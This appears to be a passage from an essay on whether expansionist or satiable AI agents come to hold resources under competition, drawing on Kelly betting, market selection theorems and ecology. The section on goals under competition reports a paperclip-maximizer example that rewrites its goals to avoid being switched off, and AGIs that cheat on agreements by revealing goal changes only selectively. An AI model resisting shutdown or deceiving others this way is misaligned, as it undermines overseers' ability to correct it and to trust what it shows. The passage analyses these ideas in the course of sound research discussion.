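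The example also assumes that the rival might use its whole strength. A rival that weighs losses against gains wouldn't give up 1,000 units to seize 100. If it loses everything it commits to an attack, 5 units of defense are enough to make the attack use up 100 units, as much as the prize is worth. Slightly more defense deters the rival, however large it has become. If the rival gets back nine-tenths of what it commits, the bounded agent needs ten times as much defense, or about 50 units. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim (1995) model an economy in which people divide their resources among production, offensive weapons and fortifications. They focus on the possibility of an equilibrium where nobody buys offensive weapons and all property is secure.

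Deterrence is weaker against a rival that wants something beyond the 100 units, such as to eliminate a future competitor. It may fail completely against Carlsmith's locusts. They want to expand no matter what they must give up and are glad to build weapons, so he sees no way to negotiate an end to an arms race with them.

Law can make private defenses unnecessary if a public force is strong enough to stop the largest expansionist. With the same advantage of 20, a force that receives 5% of everyone's resources has at least 500 units when the rival has 10,000, and it grows as the rival grows. It can also protect many owners at once, whereas owners defending themselves might each need 500 units unless they formed an alliance. But the force must be willing to act against its largest contributor, and courts must recognize the property. A bounded agent gets little help from a court that can't identify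 an attacker abroad, or from one whose laws the expansionist has helped to write.

### Goals that change under competition

An agent normally has a reason to protect its goal, because it judges any replacement by the goal it has now. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe an exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad, human-like abilities, may rewrite its utility function, which fully specifies what it cares about. It may do so when the change serves its present goal, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe what it wants.

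In one example, a paperclip maximizer predicts that its programmers may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and makes the change visible. It expects to survive as a result and make more paperclips than it otherwise would. An AGI that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change.

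Competition can push the process much further. Miller and colleagues call an environment hyper-competitive if many AGIs with the same technology need the same limited resources, don't coordinate to reduce competition, and die if they are slightly less competitive than nearby rivals. Suppose random pairs of AGIs meet every day and can cooperate reliably only if each sees that the other's values commit it to cooperating. Let *p* be the fraction of its utility function that an AGI devotes to influencing others this way. An AGI with a higher *p* makes a better ally and gets more resources. Those with a lower *p* die, the survivors keep raising theirs, and *p* approaches 1, leaving almost nothing of the original goals. Miller and colleagues compare this to perfect competition among firms, which drives profits to zero.

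An agreement to cap *p* would leave everyone better off, so this is the kind of negative-sum race that Carlsmith hopes coordination can stop. But AGIs would be tempted to cheat. One could promise to keep at least half its weight on paperclips, then go below half and show the change only to the neighbor it wanted to impress.

The goals that survive this process are those that best influence other agents, and they need not include growth. They might include keeping promises to allies, or taking revenge on blackmailers even when doing so harms the agent. A mixture of goals may survive, as when aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other. Miller and colleagues also expect some trace of an agent's original goal to remain, since a careful paperclip maximizer would accept only changes to its goals that lead to more paperclips, and would bind its later selves to the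 same rule. Without that rule, it might agree to value thumbtacks equally as part of an alliance. A stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips might then threaten it into hating paperclips too.

The process works only if a slight disadvantage is fatal, which is rarely true in real markets. Alchian's firms survive as long as they make a profit, and an agent with savings can survive being somewhat less efficient than its rivals. The process also requires agents that can edit their own goals and prove that they have done so. Ordinary competition can change an agent's goal more simply. A firm that is losing customers can rewrite the stocking agent's prompt so that the agent must also maximize sales.

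## Does aggressive growth end in ruin?

The selection argument assumes that nothing offsets the growth advantage of expansionist agents, but risk might. An agent that grows as fast as it can will take chances, and one of them may end in ruin, a loss it can't recover from. If expansionists regularly ruined themselves, bounded agents could come to hold most resources just by outlasting them.

### How much to stake

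In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out how much risk produces the fastest growth. He imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while others still offer even-money bets on them. The wire is noisy, so each report is correct only with probability p. The gambler reinvests all winnings and stakes the same fraction f of current wealth on every game.

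A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long series of bets a fraction p of them win, so the average growth rate per bet is:

g(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

The rate is highest where its slope is zero:

p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1

Under the Kelly criterion, a gambler stakes the fraction of wealth that maximizes its long-run growth rate. For an even-money bet with probability p of winning, that fraction is 2p − 1, so the best stake is nothing if p is one half or less, and 20% of wealth if p is 0.6. The table shows what happens to gamblers who start with $100 and make 100 such bets.

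| Stake | Long-run growth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets | Average wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $78 | $220,000 |
| 100% | Ruin at the first loss | $0 | $8.3 billion |

Average wealth rises with the stake because a few very lucky gamblers pull it up. Staking everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 with each bet, since 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. After 20 bets, expected wealth is about 38 times the starting amount. But the gambler must win all 20 bets to have anything left, which has a probability of 0.6^20, or about 0.004%.

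A gambler who stakes 40% always has some money left. *Betting Around the Clock* (2026) recounts how the mathematician Edward Thorp therefore counted a gambler as ruined if their wealth eventually falls below any positive floor, however low. By that definition, every stake above a critical level eventually leads to ruin. With p = 0.6, the critical stake is about 39%. An AI agent that has to pay for computing has a real floor of this kind and can go out of business long before it runs out of money.

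Even with the Kelly stake of 20%, the gambler has a 40% to 50% chance of falling to half the starting wealth at some point. This follows because the expected value of 1 divided by wealth stays the same from one bet to the next (0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1). Staking 10% cuts the chance of halving to about one in ten and keeps three-quarters of the growth. If lenders would close the business at half its starting wealth, the smaller stake is probably better.

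The formula also requires the gambler to know p. Someone who believes that p is 0.7 when it is really 0.6 will stake 40% and slowly lose money. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason.

### Caution and satiation

An agent that maximizes expected wealth values every dollar equally, so it will stake everything on each favorable bet until it loses. This needn't be a mistake by the agent's own standards. Kelly concedes that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune relative to being broke. But if the game continues indefinitely, the agent goes broke with probability 1.

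Another agent might value every doubling of its wealth equally, so that going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much to it as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. Its success then rises with the logarithm of its wealth, and it maximizes the expected logarithm by betting the Kelly stake. *The Kelly Criterion*, a Stanford web page, notes that Bernoulli proposed maximizing expected log wealth centuries before Kelly. This agent is careful with risk, but its goal is open-ended because there is always another doubling to gain.

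A satiable goal can make an agent reckless. Suppose the warehouse-stocking agent has $1 million and owes its only supplier $2 million tomorrow. Its shelves will be empty all year unless it pays. If its only way to raise the money is one even-money bet, it should bet the full $1 million, even though it has no use for more than $2 million.

An agent's choices may not show which trait produced them. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that a person who chooses a small guaranteed sum over a slim chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have no use for the large sum.

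Ruin therefore eliminates reckless agents, including some bounded ones, but not careful expansionists. An expansionist that keeps staking 20% of its wealth grows 2% per bet faster than a bounded agent that has stopped betting. Kelly showed that a gambler who uses the Kelly stake will, with probability 1, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. *Capital growth and survival strategies in a market with endogenous prices* (Zhitlukhin, 2021) extends part of this result to investors whose trades move prices.

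Kelly says his result does not depend on how the gambler values money. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* notes that maximizing long-run growth is best for an investor only if the investor has logarithmic preferences. The case for maximizing growth is stronger for populations, because selection favors whatever grows fastest.

### How AI agents handle bets

Mikaelson and colleagues offered language models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. When the gamble paid either 20 tokens or nothing, for an average of 10, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was indifferent between it and a sure 7.6 tokens, which is cautious. For GPT-5.6 the figure was about 9.5, which the researchers treat as neutral toward risk. Most newer models seem to pick the option with the higher average payoff. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused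 to choose.

These single bets don't show what a model would do with its whole budget. Neutrality toward risk ruins the gambler who stakes everything, but a Kelly gambler is also nearly neutral when a prize is tiny compared with the gambler's wealth. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution that such answers may not predict how agents behave in more realistic settings.

*KellyBench* does test a whole budget. Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League soccer season, with instructions to maximize long-term growth of their betting money. Every model lost money on average, with average losses from 8% to 90%, and 6 of the 25 runs ended with nothing. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking. In seven runs, however, the agent wrote code for it but never used it. One run of Kimi K2.5 ended when the agent accidentally staked 98% of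 its remaining money on a single match.

Poor predictions did more damage than poor staking. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, and none of the models predicted results better than the market. Without an advantage over the market, the Kelly stake is zero. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked this out and switched to penny bets, which the rules allowed. The models date from the spring of 2026, and newer ones may do better, but the experiment shows that an agent told to grow its bankroll without limit can still lose money.

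### Copies as insurance

So far each gambler has been a single agent with one pot of money. Copying weakens the argument that recklessness leads to ruin. Suppose that in each round every copy of an agent either doubles into two copies, with probability 0.6, or dies, with probability 0.4, and that each copy's luck is independent of the others'. Let q be the chance that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. Either the first copy dies at once, or it leaves two copies whose lines must both die out:

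q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solution that applies is q = 2/3, the chance that the line from a single copy dies out. A line started by 20 copies dies out only if all 20 copies' lines do, which has a probability of (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003. Each copy takes the same risk as the gambler who stakes everything, but the line as a whole will almost certainly survive, and it grows by an average of 20% a round.

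The same thing happens with money. Imagine a million gamblers who start with $1 each and stake everything they have on every round, and another million who stake 20%. Each gambler makes even-money bets on a separate coin, with a 60% chance of winning. After 20 rounds, only about 37 of those who stake everything still have any money, but each has more than $1 million. Together they hold about $38 million, while the million who stake 20% hold about $2.2 million, so an observer at that moment would conclude that staking everything is the better strategy.

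After 28 rounds, the expected number of reckless survivors is below one, and the reckless type usually disappears soon afterward. It can survive if the winners keep dividing their money among many new gamblers who bet separately. Human owners find that hard to arrange, but a software agent could start a thousand copies of itself and give each a thousandth of its money.

A steady supply of newcomers can also keep bold gamblers prominent. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models an economy where everyone receives the same income, people with different beliefs bet against one another, and newcomers occasionally replace existing agents. Successful bold bets produce enormous fortunes, so the richest agents at any given time may be recent winners who haven't had time to lose.

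### Shared and independent risks

Copying protects a lineage only if the copies don't all fail at once. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, illustrate this with animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. On sunny days, which occur 75% of the time, valley nests produce three offspring each and plateau nests produce none. On rainy days the valley floods, and only the plateau nests produce offspring, again three each. For any one animal, the valley is the better choice.

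Brennan and Lo simulated several types that started with 10 animals each. The type that always chose the valley grew to 15.9 million in 13 generations, but rain in the next generation killed them all. A type that chose the valley 75% of the time had 31,149 members before the rain, about one five-hundredth as many, but it survived and reached 174 million by generation 25.

If each nest had its own weather, always choosing the valley would be the better strategy. It would multiply the population by 2.25 per generation, compared with 1.875 for the mixed strategy, and a large population would have almost no chance of losing every nest at once. *The origin of risk aversion* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) proves more generally that selection favors risk aversion when the whole population shares a risk, and risk neutrality when individuals face independent risks. Zhang explained in a statement from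 MIT Sloan (2014) that independent risks already provide the hedging.

In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) ran 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 competing strategies, and found that selection tended to favor risk-seeking ones. In their model, however, reproduction depends on the sum of a strategy's rewards, so a single bad outcome can't wipe out all its earlier gains.

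*Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history, and population size* (Kolodny and Stern, 2017) found in simulations of two simple strategies that the way the next generation arises also affects whether risk-taking spreads. Suppose ten careful agents each earn 5 units, while ten gamblers each have a 20% chance of earning 20 and otherwise earn nothing. The gamblers earn less on average. But if developers copy only the most profitable agent, they will copy a gambler 89% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the ten wins. A market that rewards only the top performer thus encourages risks that lower an agent's average earnings.

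### Which risks AI agents face

AI agents face both independent and shared risks. Copies that serve different customers can lose a contract or make a bad purchase without affecting one another. But copies of one model share its flaws and often its supplier. A newly discovered security hole could expose all of them on the same day, and a supplier could raise its prices or withdraw the model.

Copies may also make the same choices. Mikaelson and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the 20-token gamble many times, and the sure payment it treated as equal in value to the gamble varied by only about 0.03 tokens. Rewording the question made almost no difference. A thousand copies facing the same investment might therefore all accept or all refuse it, and if they accept, together they act like one agent making a much larger bet.

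Long tasks leave more room for luck. In *KellyBench*, runs of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same season of matches ranged from a 34% profit to losing everything. But different models shared some weaknesses. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for teams newly promoted to the league, about which it had little data. An owner who spreads agents across several companies' models may therefore get less protection than they would expect from the number of suppliers.

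Even a small risk shared by all copies is enough to undo the protection that copying provides. Suppose the line that grows by 20% a round also has a 1% chance each round of a failure that destroys every copy. After 69 rounds, there is about a 50% chance that the line is gone. If it has survived, it will typically be hundreds of thousands of times larger than when it started. The line looks very successful until it fails, and its growth record shows no sign of the risk.

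Nobody knows how large this shared risk is for real AI systems. Lo and Zhao include shared failures in their model of competing AI lineages, but say they have no record of such events from which to estimate the risk. An expansionist can also reduce the risk without giving up growth by using several models, keeping money in reserve and storing backup copies, although a backup restores only the software and not the money or customers. Shared risk therefore favors expansionists that diversify over those that don't, but gives them no reason to adopt a satiable goal.

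### When someone else bears the loss

A company's owners normally lose no more than they invest. This limited liability can make an unfavorable bet attractive to them. Suppose an owner invests $10 million in a company run by an AI agent. The company borrows another $90 million and stakes all $100 million on an even-money bet with a 45% chance of winning. If it wins, the company repays the lenders and the owner gains $100 million. If it loses, the owner loses $10 million and the lenders lose $90 million. Ignoring interest, the owner's expected gain is $39.5 million, although the bet as a whole loses $10 million on average. Lenders who understood the plan would charge much more interest or refuse to lend, and capital requirements can force owners to risk more of their own money.

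Limited liability can also let an owner survive an agent's ruin. An owner could put 20% of their wealth into a new company each round, have its agent stake everything on a bet with a 60% chance of winning, then close the company and collect what is left. The agent behaves like the most reckless gambler in the table, but the owner is following the Kelly criterion exactly, and their wealth grows by 2% a round.

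Kelly described a similar case, in which a gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. An agent whose owner collects its profits and refills its budget is in the same position. Owners who keep the agents with the best average results will end up with agents that take large risks, but competition among owners favors those who limit how much each agent can lose.

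Bailouts also weaken that second pressure. Suppose a rescuer always gives back half of what a gambler loses. With a 60% chance of winning, the stake that maximizes growth rises from 20% to 80%, and growth at the best stake rises from 2% to 16% a round. A gambler who still stakes 20% grows by only 7%, and so loses share to bolder rivals. The rescue even makes it worthwhile for a gambler to stake half their wealth on a fair coin. MIT Sloan's statement includes a related warning that sustained government intervention can itself become a source of shared risk.

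In Lo and Zhao's model, each AI lineage divides its effort between copying itself and helping people, and a shared failure destroys any copies that nobody restores. Suppose such a failure has a 5% chance of happening in each training cycle, and helping people reduces a copy's normal growth by 10%. If people restore only the copies that helped them, selection favors lineages that devote half of their actions to helping, as insurance. If people restore all copies alike, helping brings no advantage and selection eliminates it. Selection also eliminates helping if lineages can repair themselves a little more than half as well as people can repair them.

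## What have economists proved about which traders and firms survive?

Kelly's gambler bets at odds that other people have set. In a market the odds are prices, and prices change as some traders grow richer than others. The market selection hypothesis is that markets shift wealth toward those who decide best, until they hold nearly all of it. Economists have proved versions of it and found conditions under which it fails. Most of their theorems compare agents that all want more, so they mainly show which other traits determine who survives.

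In Alchian's version, a firm needs only to make a profit to survive. The economist Milton Friedman went further in 1953. He argued that a business that acts like a profit maximizer, for whatever reason, will prosper and gain resources to expand, while other businesses will lose theirs. He concluded that economists could assume firms maximize profit.

Survival alone is weak evidence of good decisions. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and one player in each would have been ahead the whole time by luck. To judge what a firm's hundred-year record means, we need to know how many firms started.

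### Patience against accuracy

In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley turned Friedman's argument into a mathematical model of investors. In *The Market Organism* (2006), they work through a simple case. Suppose each year is either rainy or sunny. One security pays $1 if the year is rainy, and another pays $1 if it is sunny. Each trader saves a fraction β of their wealth and divides the savings between the two securities according to how likely they think each kind of year is. The price of the rainy-year security then equals the average probability that traders assign to rain, weighted by their wealth, and the sunny-year security is priced the same way.

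After a rainy year, traders who thought rain likely have gained from those who didn't. If q is the true probability of rain and p is the probability a trader believes in, the trader's long-run success depends on a survival index:

survival index = ln β − I, where I = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The quantity I measures the cost of wrong beliefs and is zero when p equals q. The trader with the highest index ends up with all the wealth, and the difference between two traders' indexes is the growth advantage *s* in the odds formula. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60%:

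| Trader | Saves each year | Believed chance of rain | ln β | I | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but less patient | 95% | 60% | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Patient and slightly wrong | 98% | 50% | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.040 |
| Patient and badly wrong | 98% | 40% | −0.020 | 0.081 | −0.101 |

The patient trader who is slightly wrong beats the accurate one, but slowly. With an advantage of 1.1% a year, the slightly wrong trader would need about 420 years to go from 1% of their combined wealth to half. The accurate trader could win by saving just over 96% instead of 95%. The badly wrong trader loses to both.

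Two traders with different beliefs can also have the same index, and the lead then keeps switching between them. Even with tied indexes, if more than three outcomes are possible each year, a trader whose beliefs lie in the middle of the others' will vanish, because whatever outcomes chance produces, a trader with more extreme beliefs gains more. Copies of one AI agent with the same beliefs and patience would not drive one another out in this way.

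Traders in the 1992 model follow fixed rules for saving and investing. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that a perfectly rational trader can lose to an irrational one in that model, because some rational attitudes to risk make wealth grow more slowly than the Kelly criterion does. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) lets traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. If markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome, survival then depends only on beliefs and discount factors, not on attitudes to risk. A discount factor measures how much a trader values consumption next year compared with consumption now, and equals β in the simple example.

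Traders who disagree sell each other claims that pay out only in outcomes the seller considers nearly impossible. For example, someone who is sure that half of all years are rainy will sell claims that pay out if 60% are. If the true figure is 60%, the traders who expected it end up owning nearly everything.

The theorem fails when some bets are unavailable. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, overoptimistic traders push up the price of an asset. Accurate traders sensibly respond by saving less and consuming more now, so they vanish. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, prove that in such markets a trader with wrong beliefs can survive and affect prices, even if that trader is less patient than an accurate rival. Suppose a year may bring flood, drought or normal weather, but every asset pays the same in a flood as in a drought. A trader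 who overestimates the chance of flood and underestimates the chance of drought may then never make a bet that an accurate rival can exploit.

Patience is therefore the trait that theory most strongly links to survival. An agent with an open-ended goal may lack it, like the paperclip maker that spends 4% of its resources every year.

### Why growth makes attitudes to risk matter

The 2006 theorem assumes that the economy's total output stays below a fixed limit. In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan (2008) studied a growing economy and found that survival there also depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to a trader as the trader gets richer. Doubling a trader's consumption halves the value of another dollar if relative risk aversion is 1, and cuts it to one-eighth if it is 3.

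Yan's survival index measures handicaps, so the trader with the lowest index wins:

index = impatience + cost of wrong beliefs + relative risk aversion × growth rate of the economy

Suppose two traders are equally patient and the economy grows at 2% a year. One has accurate beliefs and a risk aversion of 3, which adds 6% to its index. The other has a risk aversion of 1, which adds 2%, and wrong beliefs, which add another 2%. The trader with the lower index wins, so the mistaken trader wins with 4% against 6%. Without growth, risk aversion would add nothing to either index, and the accurate trader would win with 0% against 2%.

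Traders in a growing economy expect to be richer later. If they are highly risk-averse, extra consumption loses value quickly as they get richer, so they have less reason to save, just as they would if they were impatient. In the extreme case, satiation, extra consumption eventually has no value to them.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) show in *Market Selection* that, among traders who differ only in their beliefs, markets select for accuracy if either total output or relative risk aversion stays below some limit. If both can grow without limit, traders with wrong beliefs may keep a lasting share.

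That exception covers some satiable goals. Suppose two traders each measure success as 1 − e^(−c), where c is consumption. Success can approach 1 but never reach it, so after a certain point more consumption adds almost nothing. If the two keep disagreeing, the gap between their consumption grows by about the same amount every year. The economy grows exponentially, so each of them ends up consuming about half of the total. Mistakes therefore barely reduce a trader's share when all the traders have such goals. But if a third trader's success rises with the logarithm of consumption, that trader's consumption grows as fast as the economy. The other two traders' consumption grows by only a steady amount each year, so their combined share shrinks toward zero.

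A goal can also expand because other people are getting richer. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) models traders who compare their consumption with a general standard of living. The traders who care most about keeping up survive if their risk aversion is above 1, and those who care least survive if it is below 1. An AI agent told to match its competitors' output might likewise never have enough, even though its target at any moment is limited.

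### Learning algorithms in competition

The traders so far have fixed beliefs, but AI agents can learn. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two ways of learning in a market where every agent reinvests all its wealth. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each after every outcome. A no-regret learner needs no such list and adjusts its portfolio so that its average growth approaches that of the best fixed portfolio in hindsight. Its regret is its total shortfall in logarithmic growth relative to that portfolio.

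For any two agents n and m, at any time:

ln(n's wealth / m's wealth) = starting value + m's regret − n's regret

An agent therefore survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. Computer scientists consider a no-regret algorithm excellent if its regret grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. But a Bayesian learner's expected regret stays below a constant if the true model is among the models it considers. Against such a rival, an agent whose regret is ln T keeps about a thousandth of its starting relative wealth after 1,000 rounds, and a millionth after a million. Its relative wealth tends to zero even though its average growth rate approaches the best possible.

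Bayesian learning is fragile, however. Suppose the true chance of rain is 60%, but it is 59% in the closest model on the list. The Bayesian loses about 0.0002 in log wealth per round, forever. The no-regret learner overtakes it after roughly 52,000 rounds, which is a very long time for human investors but might be a short time for trading software. Tiny random errors in updating have a similar effect. Easley and colleagues propose combining the methods, such as following the Bayesian strategy but switching if a simulated no-regret learner does much better.

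These agents all aim to grow as fast as possible, but selection still eliminates most of them. An expansionist AI agent could lose to a bounded one that learns better, at least until the bounded one has enough resources to meet its goal.

### Firms that pay out their profits

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) reached the opposite of Friedman's conclusion about firms. In its model, a firm's earnings vary at random, and the firm goes bankrupt when its capital reaches zero. The entrepreneur chooses how much risk to take and how much to pay out. Maximizing profit means maximizing the expected total of payouts, with later payouts counting for less.

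Keeping another dollar in the firm makes bankruptcy less likely and may raise future earnings, but these benefits shrink as capital grows. Above some level, which Dutta and Radner call b\*, a dollar is worth more paid out to the owners than kept in the firm, so a profit maximizer pays out everything above b\*. Since its capital never exceeds that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Dutta and Radner prove that the firm goes bankrupt with probability 1 and that the expected time to bankruptcy is finite.

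Suppose a firm has $20 million and earns an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $10 million. If it pays out everything above $20 million, it is certain to fail. If it pays out a steady $5 million a year, it has an 86% chance of surviving forever, and if it pays out nothing, the chance is 98%.

But a firm that is certain to fail can still last a very long time. The firm that keeps its capital at or below $20 million lasts about 25 years on average. If it let its capital reach $50 million before paying anything out, it would last about 11,000 years.

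Investors may fund a firm that doesn't maximize profit if it is unusually productive, because it can pay them the market rate of return and still have money left to build a reserve. If new firms of every kind enter each year, the number that will never fail keeps growing while the number of profit maximizers levels off, so after a long time almost none of the surviving firms maximize profit. This result is about the number of firms, not the resources they hold. It also leaves out takeovers, which Dutta and Radner think might limit how much capital a cautious manager can accumulate.

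They also identify a case in which Friedman is right. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, investors would never fund an entrepreneur who did not maximize profit. AI agents come closer to this case than factories do, because software is easy to copy.

Here the entrepreneur with the open-ended goal stops growing. An entrepreneur who cares only about survival has a satiable goal, because the probability of survival cannot exceed 1, but keeps every dollar and may grow without limit.

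Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, do find that markets select for profit maximizers. Their firms cannot borrow and pay for production out of retained earnings. If two owners are equally patient, the firm with the consistently higher return on investment drives out the other. This result differs from Dutta and Radner's partly because the two papers define "profit maximization" differently. In Blume and Easley's model, the firm maximizes profit from the capital it has, and its owner separately decides how much to withdraw. In Dutta and Radner's model, the entrepreneur makes both decisions. Blume and Easley also leave out random losses, so their firms don't need a reserve.

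Patience matters here too, because a firm's survival depends on its owner's discount factor multiplied by the firm's return. For an owner with a discount factor of 0.98 whose firm turns each dollar into $1.05, the product is 1.029. For an owner with a factor of 0.95 whose firm turns each dollar into $1.07, it is only 1.017, so the second firm disappears even though it earns more on each dollar.

Even with equally patient owners, efficient firms can vanish. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two efficient firms specialize in different goods that consumers want to use together. When one firm grows too large, it oversupplies its product, the price collapses and the firm shrinks, which leads to a shortage and another boom. If consumers are unwilling enough to substitute one good for the other, these swings eliminate the specialists, leaving two less efficient firms with more balanced output.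 If the specialists merged, they could coordinate and would outcompete the less efficient firms.

Selection works differently when firms depend on investors. Investors who can see which firms are badly run never fund them, so markets have no such firms to eliminate. If investors disagree, a firm's survival depends on its backers' wealth. A badly run firm may last as long as its backers have money, and in incomplete markets mistaken backers can grow richer.

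### Harming rivals and ignoring threats

In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) shows that firms with market power may outlast profit maximizers by giving up some profit to reduce their rivals' profits by more.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost per unit, and its price in dollars is 120 minus the number of units they sell between them. If both maximize profit, each sells 40 units at $40 and earns $1,600. If one sells 60 units instead and the other still sells 40, the price falls to $20. The first firm now earns $1,200 and its rival earns $800. If each also has fixed costs of $1,000, the firm that overproduced still makes $200, while its rival loses $200 and is heading toward bankruptcy.

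An agent that wants as much money as possible this year wouldn't do this. An agent that wants to be ahead of its rival would, and so might a patient profit maximizer that expects to raise prices once the rival is gone. The strategy doesn't work for a firm too small to affect prices, and it achieves little if both firms have large reserves.

The case for patience also has an exception. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between farmers and sheriffs. A farmer invests in a crop, and a sheriff invests in the means to punish. The sheriff demands part of the harvest and punishes a farmer who refuses, but only after the harvest. Patient farmers worry more about later punishment, so sheriffs can demand more from them.

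Impatience also hurts farmers by leading them to invest less in their crops. In one version of the game, a farmer who values the next period half as much as the present gains 12% less from farming than a fully patient one, but pays the sheriff 65% less. Levine and colleagues find conditions under which a stable share of farmers remains impatient, while sheriffs evolve to be patient.

The result depends on sheriffs being able to see how patient a farmer is. Otherwise they would make the same demands of everyone, and impatience would not protect a farmer. An AI agent whose goal expires tonight might be similarly hard to extort with threats about next year, if rivals can inspect its instructions and see that such threats are useless.

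### Agents that have enough

The theorems about traders assume that more consumption always makes a trader better off. Suppose instead that one trader wants $5 million of goods every year and has no use for more, while an expansionist wants as much as it can get. The economy produces $100 million of goods a year, and both traders have accurate beliefs and can trade freely across time.

If the satiable trader is more patient than the expansionist, its consumption approaches $5 million and the expansionist gets the other $95 million. With the same patience and an open-ended goal, it would have ended up with everything. If the satiable trader is less patient and can't yet afford $5 million in every future year, it borrows against its later income, and its consumption eventually dwindles to nothing. But if it can already afford its target forever, impatience doesn't hurt it, because it gains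 nothing by consuming more today.

Growth makes the satiable trader safer but reduces its share of output. Suppose output grows at 3% a year and the expansionist has a relative risk aversion of 1. As the expansionist gets richer, it values each extra dollar less, so it charges less for the little that the satiable trader needs. The satiable trader can therefore reach its $5 million even if it is somewhat less patient than the expansionist, for example with a discount factor of 0.95 against 0.97. After a century, output is about $2 billion, and the satiable trader's $5 million is 0.25% of that.

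An agent that owns a business also has to do something with its surplus. Suppose again that the warehouse-stocking agent and the expansionist each have $50 million and earn 10% a year, and that the expansionist reinvests everything.

If the stocking agent spends its surplus on things that bring no further return, its share falls to 10% in 22 years, as before. It also follows the same kind of payout rule as Dutta and Radner's profit maximizer, so if its earnings are risky, it will eventually fail, although a large reserve can postpone the failure for thousands of years.

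If a bounded agent gives its surplus away, the result depends on who receives it. If the surplus funds new bounded agents that pass on their own surplus in the same way, bounded agents as a group keep half of all resources. If the agent's owner collects the money and invests it in the expansionist firm, the bounded share falls to 10% in 16 years instead of 22.

If the agent keeps the surplus invested, its share stays at 50%. Its goal gives it only a slight reason to do so, and no strong reason to do anything else with the money. The default its owner or developer chose for unspent funds could therefore determine whether such agents keep their share.

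## Can bounded and expansionist agents coexist?

A bounded agent that loses share may still survive, as a corner bakery can survive beside a supermarket chain. Ecologists have worked out when two competing populations can coexist and when one displaces the other.

### Competitive exclusion

The biologist Hardin (1960) wrote in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* that "complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations live in the same place in exactly the same way, the one that multiplies even slightly faster eventually displaces the other. Hardin imagines a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes $1 million, in proportion to what each holds. The depositor earning 2.01% eventually ends up with everything. If the two start with equal savings, the odds formula gives about 47,000 years before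 that depositor holds 99%.

Hardin argues that no experiment could refute this principle by itself. If two similar species continue to coexist, ecologists will conclude that they differ in some unnoticed way. The principle therefore can't show that bounded agents will disappear, but it implies that any that last must differ from expansionists in how they get the resources they need. Having a different goal isn't enough, because two agents with different goals may still need the same customers and computers.

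### The competition equations

The Lotka–Volterra equations, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, describe competitors that overlap only partly. Let E be the number of expansionist agents and B the number of bounded ones, all of equal size, so that a type's share of agents is also its share of resources:

dE/dt = r_E × E × (1 − (E + a·B)/K_E)

dB/dt = r_B × B × (1 − (B + b·E)/K_B)

- dE/dt and dB/dt are the rates at which the two numbers change.
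- r_E and r_B are the growth rates each type would have with no crowding at all.
- K_E and K_B are the carrying capacities, the numbers at which each type would stop growing if it had the market to itself.
- a is the amount one bounded agent takes from the expansionists, compared with what one more expansionist would take from them.
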